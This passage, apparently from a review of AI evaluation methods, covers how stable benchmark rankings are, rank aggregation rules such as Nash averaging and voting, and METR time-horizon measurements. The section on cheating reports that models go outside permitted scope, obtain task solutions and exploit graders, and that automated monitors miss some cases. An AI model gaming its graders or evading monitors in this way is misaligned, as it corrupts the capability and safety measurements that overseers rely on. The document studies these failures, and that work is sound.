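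In the planning track, the public and hidden scores of 20 teams had a Spearman correlation of 0.69. The correlation was −0.13 for the 13 teams in the execution track. The public leader's score fell from 8 solved scenarios to 5, while two other teams rose from 5 to 7.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* uses this apparent failure to transfer as evidence that rankings are unstable, but it calls the execution result only suggestive and gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.64 to 0.45. With 11 scenarios, a team that solves half of them has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so luck alone could easily produce changes of two or three scenarios. The contest can't show how much of the reshuffling came from the new equipment.

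The overall result depended on the weights as well. Execution counted for 60% of the final score and planning for 40%, and the winning team led by 0.23 points. A calculation from the published scores shows that the runner-up would have won if execution had counted for less than about 56%. The organisers tried 80 combinations of the execution weight and the scale of a minor component of the score, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

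*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) compared how ten models behaved in a nearly empty sandbox and in four simulated public-service offices, which had records on matters such as budgets and hospital staffing. The models received open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want." The researchers recorded how often each model produced something (a file or a task it set itself) and how often it read the available records.

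The models' rankings by production were similar in the sandbox and the offices, with a Spearman correlation of 0.79, and the same three models were the most productive in both. The correlation for rankings by reading was only 0.19.

Both figures need some care. Six of the ten models produced nothing in the sandbox, so it couldn't rank them against one another. One of the six, Qwen2.5-7B, produced something in 18% of its office runs. The sandbox measure of reading depends on two files, while the offices have nine to eleven. Kozachek and Srivastava say that the sandbox can't show which models will use real records.

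Frequent output isn't a sign of ability here, either. Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its office runs, but in more than half of them it wrote only boilerplate. When the researchers' university used the test to choose an assistant for admissions advice, it picked one of the least productive models, because none of that model's files contradicted the records.

### Smaller tests that keep the order

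Other researchers have found agent rankings to be very stable. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks can stand in for the whole, using data from seven HAL benchmarks and from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 101 agents with 23 scaffolds work at a computer's command line.

Ndzomga's selection rule keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. Tasks that nearly all agents solve or nearly all fail do little to separate them. If a share $p$ of agents solves a task, the task's information about agents' ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which SFL also uses to choose training levels.

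To imitate real use, Ndzomga chose tasks using some agents' results and tested them on other agents. The held-out agents were a random fifth, all those with a particular scaffold, or those that joined the leaderboard later. With the best selection method for each benchmark, rankings on the chosen tasks had an average Spearman correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full ranking, depending on which agents were held out. Averaged over all selection methods, the correlation was 0.85 to 0.91.

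Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much worse. The share of variance they explained fell from 0.90 in the easiest procedure to 0.54 in the hardest, and on Online Mind2Web some predictions were worse than guessing the average score for every agent. The predicted ranking can still be accurate, because an error that lowers every agent's predicted score by 15 points doesn't change their order.

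How well a subset of tasks reproduced the full ranking depended on which tasks were chosen. Random subsets often did well on average, but the worst one on Online Mind2Web had a correlation of only 0.54 with the full ranking. Choosing the hardest tasks worked poorly, with an average correlation of 0.64, because most agents failed all of them. On SciCode, only four of the 65 tasks had pass rates between 30% and 70%, and those four gave a correlation of 0.74.

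These correlations are less impressive than they seem, because the subset is part of the benchmark it is supposed to predict. If the scores on two halves of a benchmark varied equally but were uncorrelated, each half would still have a correlation of 0.71 with the total. If each half instead had a correlation of 0.94 with the total, the correlation between the halves would be about 0.77. That is still good agreement, and it is a fairer guide to how well one set of tasks predicts another.

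Ndzomga's results are also compatible with Hardy and colleagues' low reliability figures for models. Ndzomga ranks fixed combinations of model and scaffold on tasks from the same benchmark, a kind of ranking that Hardy and colleagues found highly reliable. Neither result shows that the models would keep their order with other scaffolds or on another benchmark.

How far a test suite can shrink without changing the ranking much depends on the field. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) chose datasets by general features, such as size, without using any model's results. In time-series classification, the ranking from five of 112 datasets had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. For recommender systems, careful selection from 30 datasets was hardly better than choosing at random.

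### Why the order sometimes survives

The best-known evidence for stable rankings is the replication of ImageNet by Recht and colleagues. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites it for the opposite finding, as a classical result that "ranks fall under modest distributional shift". Accuracy fell sharply in the replication, but Recht and colleagues describe the order of the models in their introduction as "almost exactly preserved".

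A model's accuracy on the new images was close to a straight-line function of its accuracy on the old ones:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

The slope is above 1, so better models lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with a slope of 1.69. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old test images over the years, the later, better models should have lost more.

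"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" compares three versions of a new ImageNet test, all built from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in how many human annotators had to agree that a picture showed the right object. Average accuracy varied by about 14 points between the versions, roughly as much as it varied among all the modern networks in the study. Yet for each version, the networks' accuracies lay close to a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on the original test.

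Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Each classifier $j$ has a single number for its skill, $s_j$, and each image has a single number for its difficulty. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the accuracy of classifier $j$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s_j - m}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right),$$

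where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. Changing $m$ or $\sigma$ changes every score, but the classifier with the higher skill always scores higher. With $\sigma = 1$, classifiers with skills of 1 and 0.5 score 76% and 64% when $m$ is 0. When $m$ rises to 1, they score 50% and 36%. Both lose more than 25 points, and their order stays the same.

Recht and colleagues don't claim that this is the true explanation, but it shows that a stable ranking requires the new test to reward the same skill as the old one. Their new photographs came from the same website and showed the same 1,000 kinds of object, so mainly the difficulty changed. Moving from coding to web browsing changes which skills count. If one agent is better at coding and another at web browsing, a single number for skill no longer describes either of them.

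Scores on two benchmarks also correlate less when the models being compared are closer in ability. Suppose a model's score on any one benchmark typically differs from its general level by 5 points, depending on how well the benchmark suits it. If the models' general levels have a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected correlation between two benchmarks is 225/(225 + 25), or 0.9. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the expected correlation is only 0.5.

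Recht and colleagues retested a decade of ImageNet classifiers, whose original accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%. This wide spread helped the classifiers keep their ranking. Wide differences also helped 15 language models keep theirs when researchers gave them school mathematics problems with new names and numbers. The leading language models have much closer scores, which is one reason Hardy and colleagues found low reliability.

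Even on ImageNet, the order of the best models changed somewhat. The original leader, with 82.9%, dropped to third on the new images, and the fourth-place model, with 82.5%, rose to first. Both scored a rounded 72.2% on the new test.

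## Ranking rules meant to depend less on the mix of tasks

Benchmarks often contain several versions of nearly the same task. *Dual Exam* (2026), which tests agents in four domains, has 200 social cases from only 40 templates. Each extra version adds weight to whatever its template tests. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with three agents and three tasks. The last column of the table shows what happens if task 3 appears twice.

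| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Mean with task 3 twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 83.5 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 87.75 |

The second copy reverses the whole ranking, although it adds no information about the agents. Several researchers have looked for ranking rules without this weakness, mostly in game theory and voting theory. Their rules apply equally to learning algorithms, trained policies and language models.

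### A game between agents and tasks

Balduzzi and colleagues' own rule, *Nash averaging*, finds the task weights by solving a game. One player picks an agent and the other picks a task, and neither sees the other's choice. The first player wants the agent's score on the task to be high, and the second wants it to be low. Always picking A would be a mistake, because the opponent could answer with task 3 and hold the score to 76. Both players therefore choose at random, with probabilities $p$ and $q$ that solve

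$$\max_p \min_q \sum_{i,j} p_i\, S_{ij}\, q_j,$$

where $S_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s score on task $j$. At the solution, a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own probabilities. If there are several solutions, the rule takes the one with the most even probabilities. An agent's Nash average is its average score with the probabilities $q$ as task weights.

In the example, the first player picks A with probability 0.61 and C with probability 0.39. The second player picks task 1 with probability 0.70 and task 3 with probability 0.30, and never picks task 2. Under these weights, A and C both average 85.06 and B averages 85, so A and C tie for first.

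If task 3 appears twice, the second player can split the weight of 0.30 between the two copies in any way without changing any agent's average. The most even solution gives each copy 0.15. Balduzzi and colleagues' original example has a near-copy of task 3, on which the agents score 77, 84 and 98. The second player gives the near-copy no weight, and the Nash averages again stay the same.

Nash averaging also ignores copies of agents. Such copies can distort ratings based on matches. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, each with probability 0.9. All three get the same Elo rating, the kind used in chess. If a copy of C enters, B's rating rises to 126 points above A's.

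Balduzzi and colleagues applied their method to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, counting human players as one of the agents. Humans tied for first place with the best algorithms of the time. The researchers concluded that the suite had too many games that suit those algorithms and too few that test specifically human skills. But the tie is weak evidence for this, because all agents that the first player picks with positive probability have the same Nash average by construction.

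### What Nash averaging gives up

The weights depend on which agents take part. Suppose agent D joins A, B and C and scores 90, 94 and 80 on the three tasks, slightly better than A on each. The second player shifts some weight from task 1 to task 3, which lowers A's Nash average from 85.06 to 84.23. B stays at 85 and overtakes A, although neither agent's task scores have changed. A plain mean would keep A ahead of B.

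Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found the same problem in real data. With eight algorithms and 54 Atari games, Nash averaging gave all the weight to four games and produced a four-way tie for first. When they added human players and an agent that acts at random, all the weight again went to four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. Humans also replaced one of the original four leaders in the tie. Rescaling may explain part of this change, since new agents can change the lowest and highest scores used to normalise each game.

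Concentrating the weight on a few tasks can also hide an agent's clear lead. AgentBench tests language models as agents on eight tasks, and GPT-4 came first on seven of them. Nash averaging gave 86.5% of the weight to web shopping, the one task where GPT-4 did not come first, and the rest to household tasks. GPT-4 therefore tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. CVaR also uses unfavourable mixes of tasks, but limits how much weight any one task can gain.

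Lanctot and colleagues' most basic objection is that a rule that ignores copies leaves users no way to indicate which tasks are important. If a company does twice as much of the work in task 3, listing that task twice is a sensible way to represent the target distribution, but Nash averaging ignores the duplicate. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights. They also point out that a small change in the data can make the equilibrium jump. In one of their examples with three agents, such a change drops an agent's rating from 0 to about −1.5.

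Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extend the protection against copies to games with more than two players and only partly opposed interests. In one such game, two players each pick a model and a third picks a task that separates the two models well, rather than simply the hardest one. On 18 tasks from LiveBench, a language model benchmark, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Each was strong on different tasks, and Marris and colleagues argue that choosing between them would require further assumptions. Copies still have no effect on the ratings, so users still can't add copies of a task to show how often that kind of task occurs.

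### Treating tasks as voters

Voting rules use only the order of the agents on each task. The tasks serve as voters and the agents as candidates. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, offer eight such rules, and Lanctot and colleagues compare nine. The main kinds are:

- **Plurality** counts how many tasks an agent wins.
- **Borda** gives points for every position, so with three agents a first place is worth 2 points and a second place 1.
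- **Condorcet methods** compare agents in pairs. If one agent beats each of the others on more tasks than it loses, it wins overall. The methods differ in what they do when no agent manages this.
- **Maximal lotteries** solve a game over the margins of these pairwise comparisons and give each agent a probability of winning.

These rules need no common scale, so an evaluator can combine seconds, dollars and percentages without deciding how many seconds a dollar is worth. They also remove the hidden weights that normalising introduces. But the size of a lead no longer counts, so a win by 0.1 points has the same effect as a win by 50.

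Lanctot and colleagues found that the order of the eight algorithms was different on each of 54 Atari games. Yet all nine voting rules ranked Rainbow first, and only A3C changed position relative to the others, so the choice among these rules mattered little for these results. But every rule gave each of the same 54 games one vote, so their agreement isn't evidence that the ranking would hold for a different mix of games.

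Voting rules can be as sensitive to copied tasks as the mean is. In the first table, tasks 1 and 2 rank the agents A, B, C, and task 3 ranks them in reverse, so A beats both rivals by two tasks to one. With one extra copy of task 3, every pair ties two to two, and with two extra copies, C beats both rivals by three to two. When Lanctot and colleagues describe some of their rules as safe against clones, they mean copies of agents, not of tasks.

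Users can still control the weights by giving a task several votes. But with any Condorcet method that returns a definite winner, an agent could rank first on each of two sets of tasks and not on the two combined. This can't happen with averages, because they are linear in the task weights. Maximal lotteries avoid the problem by returning probabilities, which is one reason Lanctot and colleagues favour them.

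The choice of rule can matter more on other benchmarks. Rofin and colleagues re-ranked the systems on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests. The human baseline rose from 15th place by mean score to second by plurality, because people had the best results on several tasks. The Borda rule left the order of the top three systems unchanged.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can have every property people might want. Applied to benchmarks with at least three agents, his theorem says that no rule based only on the tasks' rankings can always meet four conditions:

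1. The rule turns any combination of task rankings into a consistent overall ranking.
2. If A is above B on every task, A is above B overall.
3. No single task determines the overall ranking regardless of the others.
4. The overall order of A and B depends only on how they compare on each task, and not on any third agent.

Simple majority voting can fail the first condition. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, compared three language models on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and length of output. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each time on two of the three measures.

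Many benchmarks rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that they win. Win rate fails the fourth condition because adding a model can change how two others rank. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with three models and nine tasks, in which the first and second models tie with ten wins each. A fourth model is then added that loses to the second on all nine tasks but beats the first on three. The second model now has 19 wins and the first has 16, although their results against each other have not changed.

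Rofin and colleagues measured how often this happens on GLUE by starting with two random systems, adding others one at a time, and counting how often the first two changed order. The pair changed order an average of 8.0 times with Borda, 2.8 times with Copeland's rule (a Condorcet method), and never with the mean, which doesn't use other systems' results. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to mean scores because they use more than rankings, but the tasks' scores must be on comparable scales. If evaluators normalise by the best known result, as in XLand, a new agent can again change the order of old ones.

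### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily rankings change on existing benchmarks. They define diversity as one minus Kendall's W, so it is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 when the rankings look unrelated.

For benchmarks that average scores, they measure sensitivity by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. They treat this change as irrelevant because it keeps the models' expected order on that task. If a share $\alpha$ of the answers stays intact, a model's expected score goes from $s$ to $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)c$, where $c$ is the score on random answers. All gaps between models on that task shrink by the factor $\alpha$, which has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the task's weight by $\alpha$. Their test is thus a search for the task weights that change the ranking most, and the weights in this search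 could differ by a factor of 100 or more.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% |

OpenLLM combines six quite different tests, including mathematics, science questions and common sense. Across the benchmarks in this part of the study, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with one measure of sensitivity, the share of reversed pairs, and 0.77 with another, the largest change in any model's rank.

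These figures are close to worst cases, because a search algorithm chose the weights that changed the rankings the most that it could find. With weights that differ by at most a factor of two, the share of reversed pairs on OpenLLM falls to 13%, or a Kendall's tau of 0.74, but one of the 100 models still moves about 45 places.

For benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models whose addition would reorder them. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was lower for these benchmarks, at 0.61 for reversed pairs and 0.50 for rank changes. In one test of only 26 image generators, the additions reversed 40% of pairs, or about four of the ten pairs among the top five.

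Part of the trade-off follows from dominance. If all of a benchmark's tasks rank the models the same way, its overall ranking is perfectly stable, but any one of the tasks would give the same ranking. High sensitivity therefore doesn't show that a benchmark is bad, because it may mean that the models have different strengths, which a single ranking can't express. Sensitivity probably also depends on how close the models are in performance, since Zhang and Hardt used only OpenLLM's top 100 models.

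### When majority voting gives a consistent ranking

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to cope with every conceivable combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues point out that real benchmarks may never produce the difficult combinations. They study three patterns, any one of which guarantees that majority voting gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions (the first two patterns also require an odd number of voters):

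- *Single-peaked* rankings fit a single line of models. Each voter has a favourite somewhere on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. For instance, if the models are in order of size, speed may favour the small end and accuracy the large end.
- In *group-separable* rankings, any set of models splits into two groups such that every voter puts one group entirely above or entirely below the other.
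- In *distance-restricted* rankings, any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models.

The voters in their experiments are measures such as accuracy and running time, and each task gets its own ranking. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one pattern held on all 57 subjects.

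That figure depends heavily on the measures. When all the measures were versions of accuracy, the rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 99% of combinations, as expected for measures that are nearly the same. When the measures included running time or output length, this share was 33%. Most of the sets also had only three to five models, and larger sets fit the patterns less often.

Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a machine learning repository, only four fit any of the patterns. The patterns are sufficient but not necessary for a consistent ranking, and majority voting still gave one on 40 datasets. On another 21, one model beat all the others even though the full ranking contained a cycle. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest shortlisting the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. This shortlist left out at least one model on 18 of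 the 19.

These patterns protect a ranking against new agents but not against new tasks. If the tasks in the first table are treated as voters, their rankings of the three agents are single-peaked, with B in the middle of the line, and majority voting puts A first. After two more copies of task 3 are added, the rankings are still single-peaked, but majority voting puts C first.

### Publishing the weights under which each agent leads

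Evaluators can also publish a score profile, meaning each agent's score on each kind of task, and state which weights put which agent first. In the first table, if tasks 1 and 2 have equal weights, A leads when task 3 counts for less than 39% of the total and C leads when it counts for more. B doesn't lead under any weights, because the better of A and C always averages at least 85.06. Copying task 3 changes the leader because it raises that task's share from 33% to 50%. Readers who know how common each kind of task is in their own work can use the profile to choose between A and C.

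*DSAEval* (2026) reports such a range for 13 data science agents. Its overall score combines marks for reasoning, code and final results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 60 of the 66 sets of weights tried, and MiMo-V2-Pro came first with the six that favoured code most. When there are three categories, each set of weights can also be shown as a point on a triangular plot. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) colours each point by the model that ranks first with those weights, and uses grey where the top two are too close to rank.

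With more tasks, an evaluator can compute whether any set of weights would make an agent win. Rofin and colleagues did this for the 22 systems on SuperGLUE, counting a system as a winner if it lost to no other system in weighted pairwise votes. Ten systems could win under some weights, and the other twelve couldn't win however a user weighted the measures. T5, one of the ten, wins if just two of the measures share all the weight.

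Another option is to sample weights at random, but this gives a less direct answer. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) drew 100,000 random sets of weights for the questions in several language tests. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, the top two models swapped places in about half the draws, as one would expect if they were practically tied. On CNN/Daily Mail, a test of summarising news, there were almost no swaps. Random weights usually don't resemble any particular user's needs, so a model that leads under most of them may not lead under weights that match those needs.

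Recent agent benchmarks now include simpler checks of this kind. *Dual Exam* normally weights every test item equally. Weighting its four domains equally instead keeps GPT-6 Astra in first place but moves DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from sixth to second. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests language models on programming tasks for digital tokens, removes each of its 41 groups of related tasks in turn. Kendall's tau between each resulting ranking and the full ranking never falls below 0.92, and the leader changes only when one particular group is removed.

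All of these methods use existing scores. XLand's generator never produced a chasm, so none of the methods could have revealed that XLand's agent would fall into one.

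## How dangerous capability evaluations choose their tasks

A developer that tests a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as attacking computer networks, needs to know how good the model is, not just which of two agents (language models with scaffolds) is better, as a company choosing between them for its work would. This is because developers' safety frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger precautions such as tighter security or a delayed release.

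Models can keep the same ranking across test sets while their absolute scores change. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, for example, the classifiers stayed in nearly the same order, but the original leader's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. A rule requiring precautions above 75% accuracy would have applied to that classifier on the old images but not on the new ones.

Average scores also measure danger poorly, because a single strength may be enough to cause harm. Suppose one model solves 90% of network attack tasks but only 10% of the tasks in each of four other areas, while another solves 30% of the tasks in each of the five areas. The second model has the higher average (30% against 26%), but the first would be far more useful to an attacker.

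### Where the tasks come from

In cybersecurity, evaluators can let the model attack a cyber range, a realistic simulated network with deliberate weaknesses. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies a new model), quoted in *How good is Mythos?*, Anthropic's private ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials because real networks often have these weaknesses. One range simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more.

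The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step range called The Last Ones. The model was the first to complete all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts.

Ranking models by completed attacks can give a different order from ranking them by average progress. Suppose model A always gets through 20 steps of a 32-step attack, while model B completes all 32 in two attempts out of ten and stops after 10 in the others. A averages 20 steps and B 14.4, but only B ever completes the attack. All ten attempts also use the same network, so they provide little evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

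Biology is harder to test directly, because evaluators can't let a model help make a pathogen. They use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work, or trials in which volunteers plan a harmless procedure with or without a model's help. A written plan doesn't test practical laboratory work. As with Li's missing benchmark questions, reweighting the answers cannot show how a model would affect a stage that none of the questions covers.

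The best-known tests of autonomous work come from METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Designers make them self-contained and well specified so that a program can score the results. This requirement excludes work that depends on other people or on long familiarity with a project, and work whose success is hard to define. METR acknowledges that most jobs have some of these features.

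METR's designers write the tasks by hand, so evaluators can't draw a fresh sample from a generator as they can with Procgen. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

### From tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. A model's horizon is the time humans take to complete tasks that the model succeeds at in 50% of attempts. It measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter.

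METR calculates it as follows.

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR introduced in January 2026 had no usable measurement, so an expert's value stands in.
2. METR chooses and adjusts a scaffold for the model on a small development set, then runs the agent six times on each test task.
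3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, $p$, to the human time, $t$:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

4. It finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. The left side is zero there, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 0.6, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours then has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes.

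In METR's original method, each model has its own slope, so which of two models has the longer horizon can depend on the success rate used. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.4 has an 80% horizon of 22 minutes. A second model with a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope of 0.8 has an 80% horizon of 54 minutes.

Similar tasks are grouped into 79 families, and the fit also accounts for this grouping. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one. With equal weights for all tasks, it would count 16 times as much.

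How long a task takes people explains only part of its difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If half of the tasks it always solved were replaced with tasks like those it always failed, its success rate in this range would drop from 50% to 33%, even though the tasks would take people just as long.

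Such a change halves the odds of success. If it happened at every length and $\beta$ were 0.6, GPT-5's horizon would shrink to about one hour. More generally, when the log-odds of every model fall by $\delta$ and all models share the same slope, every horizon shrinks by the same factor:

$$2^{(\alpha-\delta)/\beta} = 2^{\alpha/\beta} \times 2^{-\delta/\beta}.$$

The ranking and the growth rate stay the same. But if a developer had set a threshold at two hours, GPT-5 would drop below it.

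### What changes the level and what changes the trend

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less robust. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

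The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals. If METR did, the longest tasks would take a typical professional longer than the recorded times, and horizons would have grown faster than the plot shows.

METR revised its suite in January 2026, expanding it from 170 to 228 tasks and raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) compared the old trend with a hybrid one that used new estimates where available and old ones for the earliest models. Both gave a doubling time of 196 days. For models since 2023, however, the new suite gave a doubling time of 131 days, about 20% faster growth than on the old suite.

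Statistical choices also matter more near the top of the scale. METR later found a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme values in a fit. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, fixing the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. Because the correction was larger for recent models, it also changed the estimated growth rate.

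Even the expanded suite soon became too easy. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 12.5 times the lower, a gap equal to nearly 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The suite had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) also called the suite nearly saturated, and METR later marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

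The scale is also hard to read as an amount of ability. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models and let task difficulty vary freely with the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

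Time horizons vary even more between domains. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A single "time horizon" reported for a model is therefore its horizon on one suite of tasks.

Growth rates differ less, but small differences compound. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about 5 months on another benchmark, using human times estimated by a language model, and calls this fairly consistent with METR's 7 months. Over two years, though, the horizon grows 28-fold if it doubles every 5 months and 11-fold if it doubles every 7. The different periods may explain much of this gap, since the WeirdML data begin in 2023 and METR's estimate for models since then is 4.3 months.

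The timing and size of changes in the trend also depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October.

### Longer tasks and harder judgements

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, published on November 20. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

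The same models did worse on tasks that require judgement. They failed to design useful evaluations and, Newsroom America reports, scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks where a program can check the answer, and METR's earlier suite consisted of such tasks.

Internal company data suggest that the difference could be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates METR horizons at 80% success that are 33 times those based on work at OpenAI and 41 times those based on work at Google. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from a general capability index, which may account for some of the gap. The tasks also differ. METR's human testers start without the background knowledge of a project that company staff already have, so the same job may take the testers much longer.

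Which set of figures is more relevant depends on the threat. Searching for a flaw that lets an attacker into a server resembles METR's original tasks, because the attacker can easily tell when an attempt has worked. The internal figures are more relevant to the possibility that models could run an AI research programme without people, since that work includes choosing what to study. A framework that applies one horizon to both threats could be too strict about one and too lenient about the other.

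### Twenty-five scenarios for cheating

Evaluators also measure how often models cheat in tests. Suppose an evaluator runs five models in 25 equally weighted scenarios and gets these results.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| A | 1% |
| B | 4% |
| C | 8% |
| D | 50% |
| E | 60% |

Each scenario contributes at most 4 percentage points to a model's rate, so the 3-point gap between A and B could come from a single scenario. Replacing one scenario could reverse the order of any two of A, B and C, but C and D would keep their order even if any five were replaced.

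The standard error of a model's cheating rate depends on how its cheating is spread across scenarios. If B always cheats in some scenarios and never in others, and the 25 scenarios are a random sample from a wider set, the standard error is about 4 points. If B cheats at a similar rate in every scenario, the error depends mainly on the number of runs and could be much smaller. Cheating rates for each scenario would show which case better describes B.

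The 25 scenarios therefore support dividing models broadly into those that seldom cheat and those that often do, but they are much weaker evidence of how models rank within each group. They also don't establish how often a model cheats in everyday use, because everyday work may not offer the same opportunities to cheat, or offer them as often.

The definition of cheating also affects the measured cheating rate. UK AISI counts a run as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. An automated monitor reviews the model's reasoning and actions. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. If a monitor missed half of each model's cheating, the ranking would be correct but every measured rate would be half its true value.

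Cheating can also make capability scores too high. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, found models cheating in its agent benchmarks. Some got hold of a task's solution, and others exploited the program that graded them. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such runs, and rescores any they find before it estimates a model's time horizon.

### Limits based on predicting text

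OpenAI's leaders have proposed a measure that involves no tasks. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He says most modern AI techniques make use of intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data.

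Perplexity comes from the probabilities that a model gives to the actual text. Its logarithm, which developers call the pretraining loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the tokens, the pieces into which the model divides the text. Lower values are better. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

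A week later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, using perplexity as a shared measure. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

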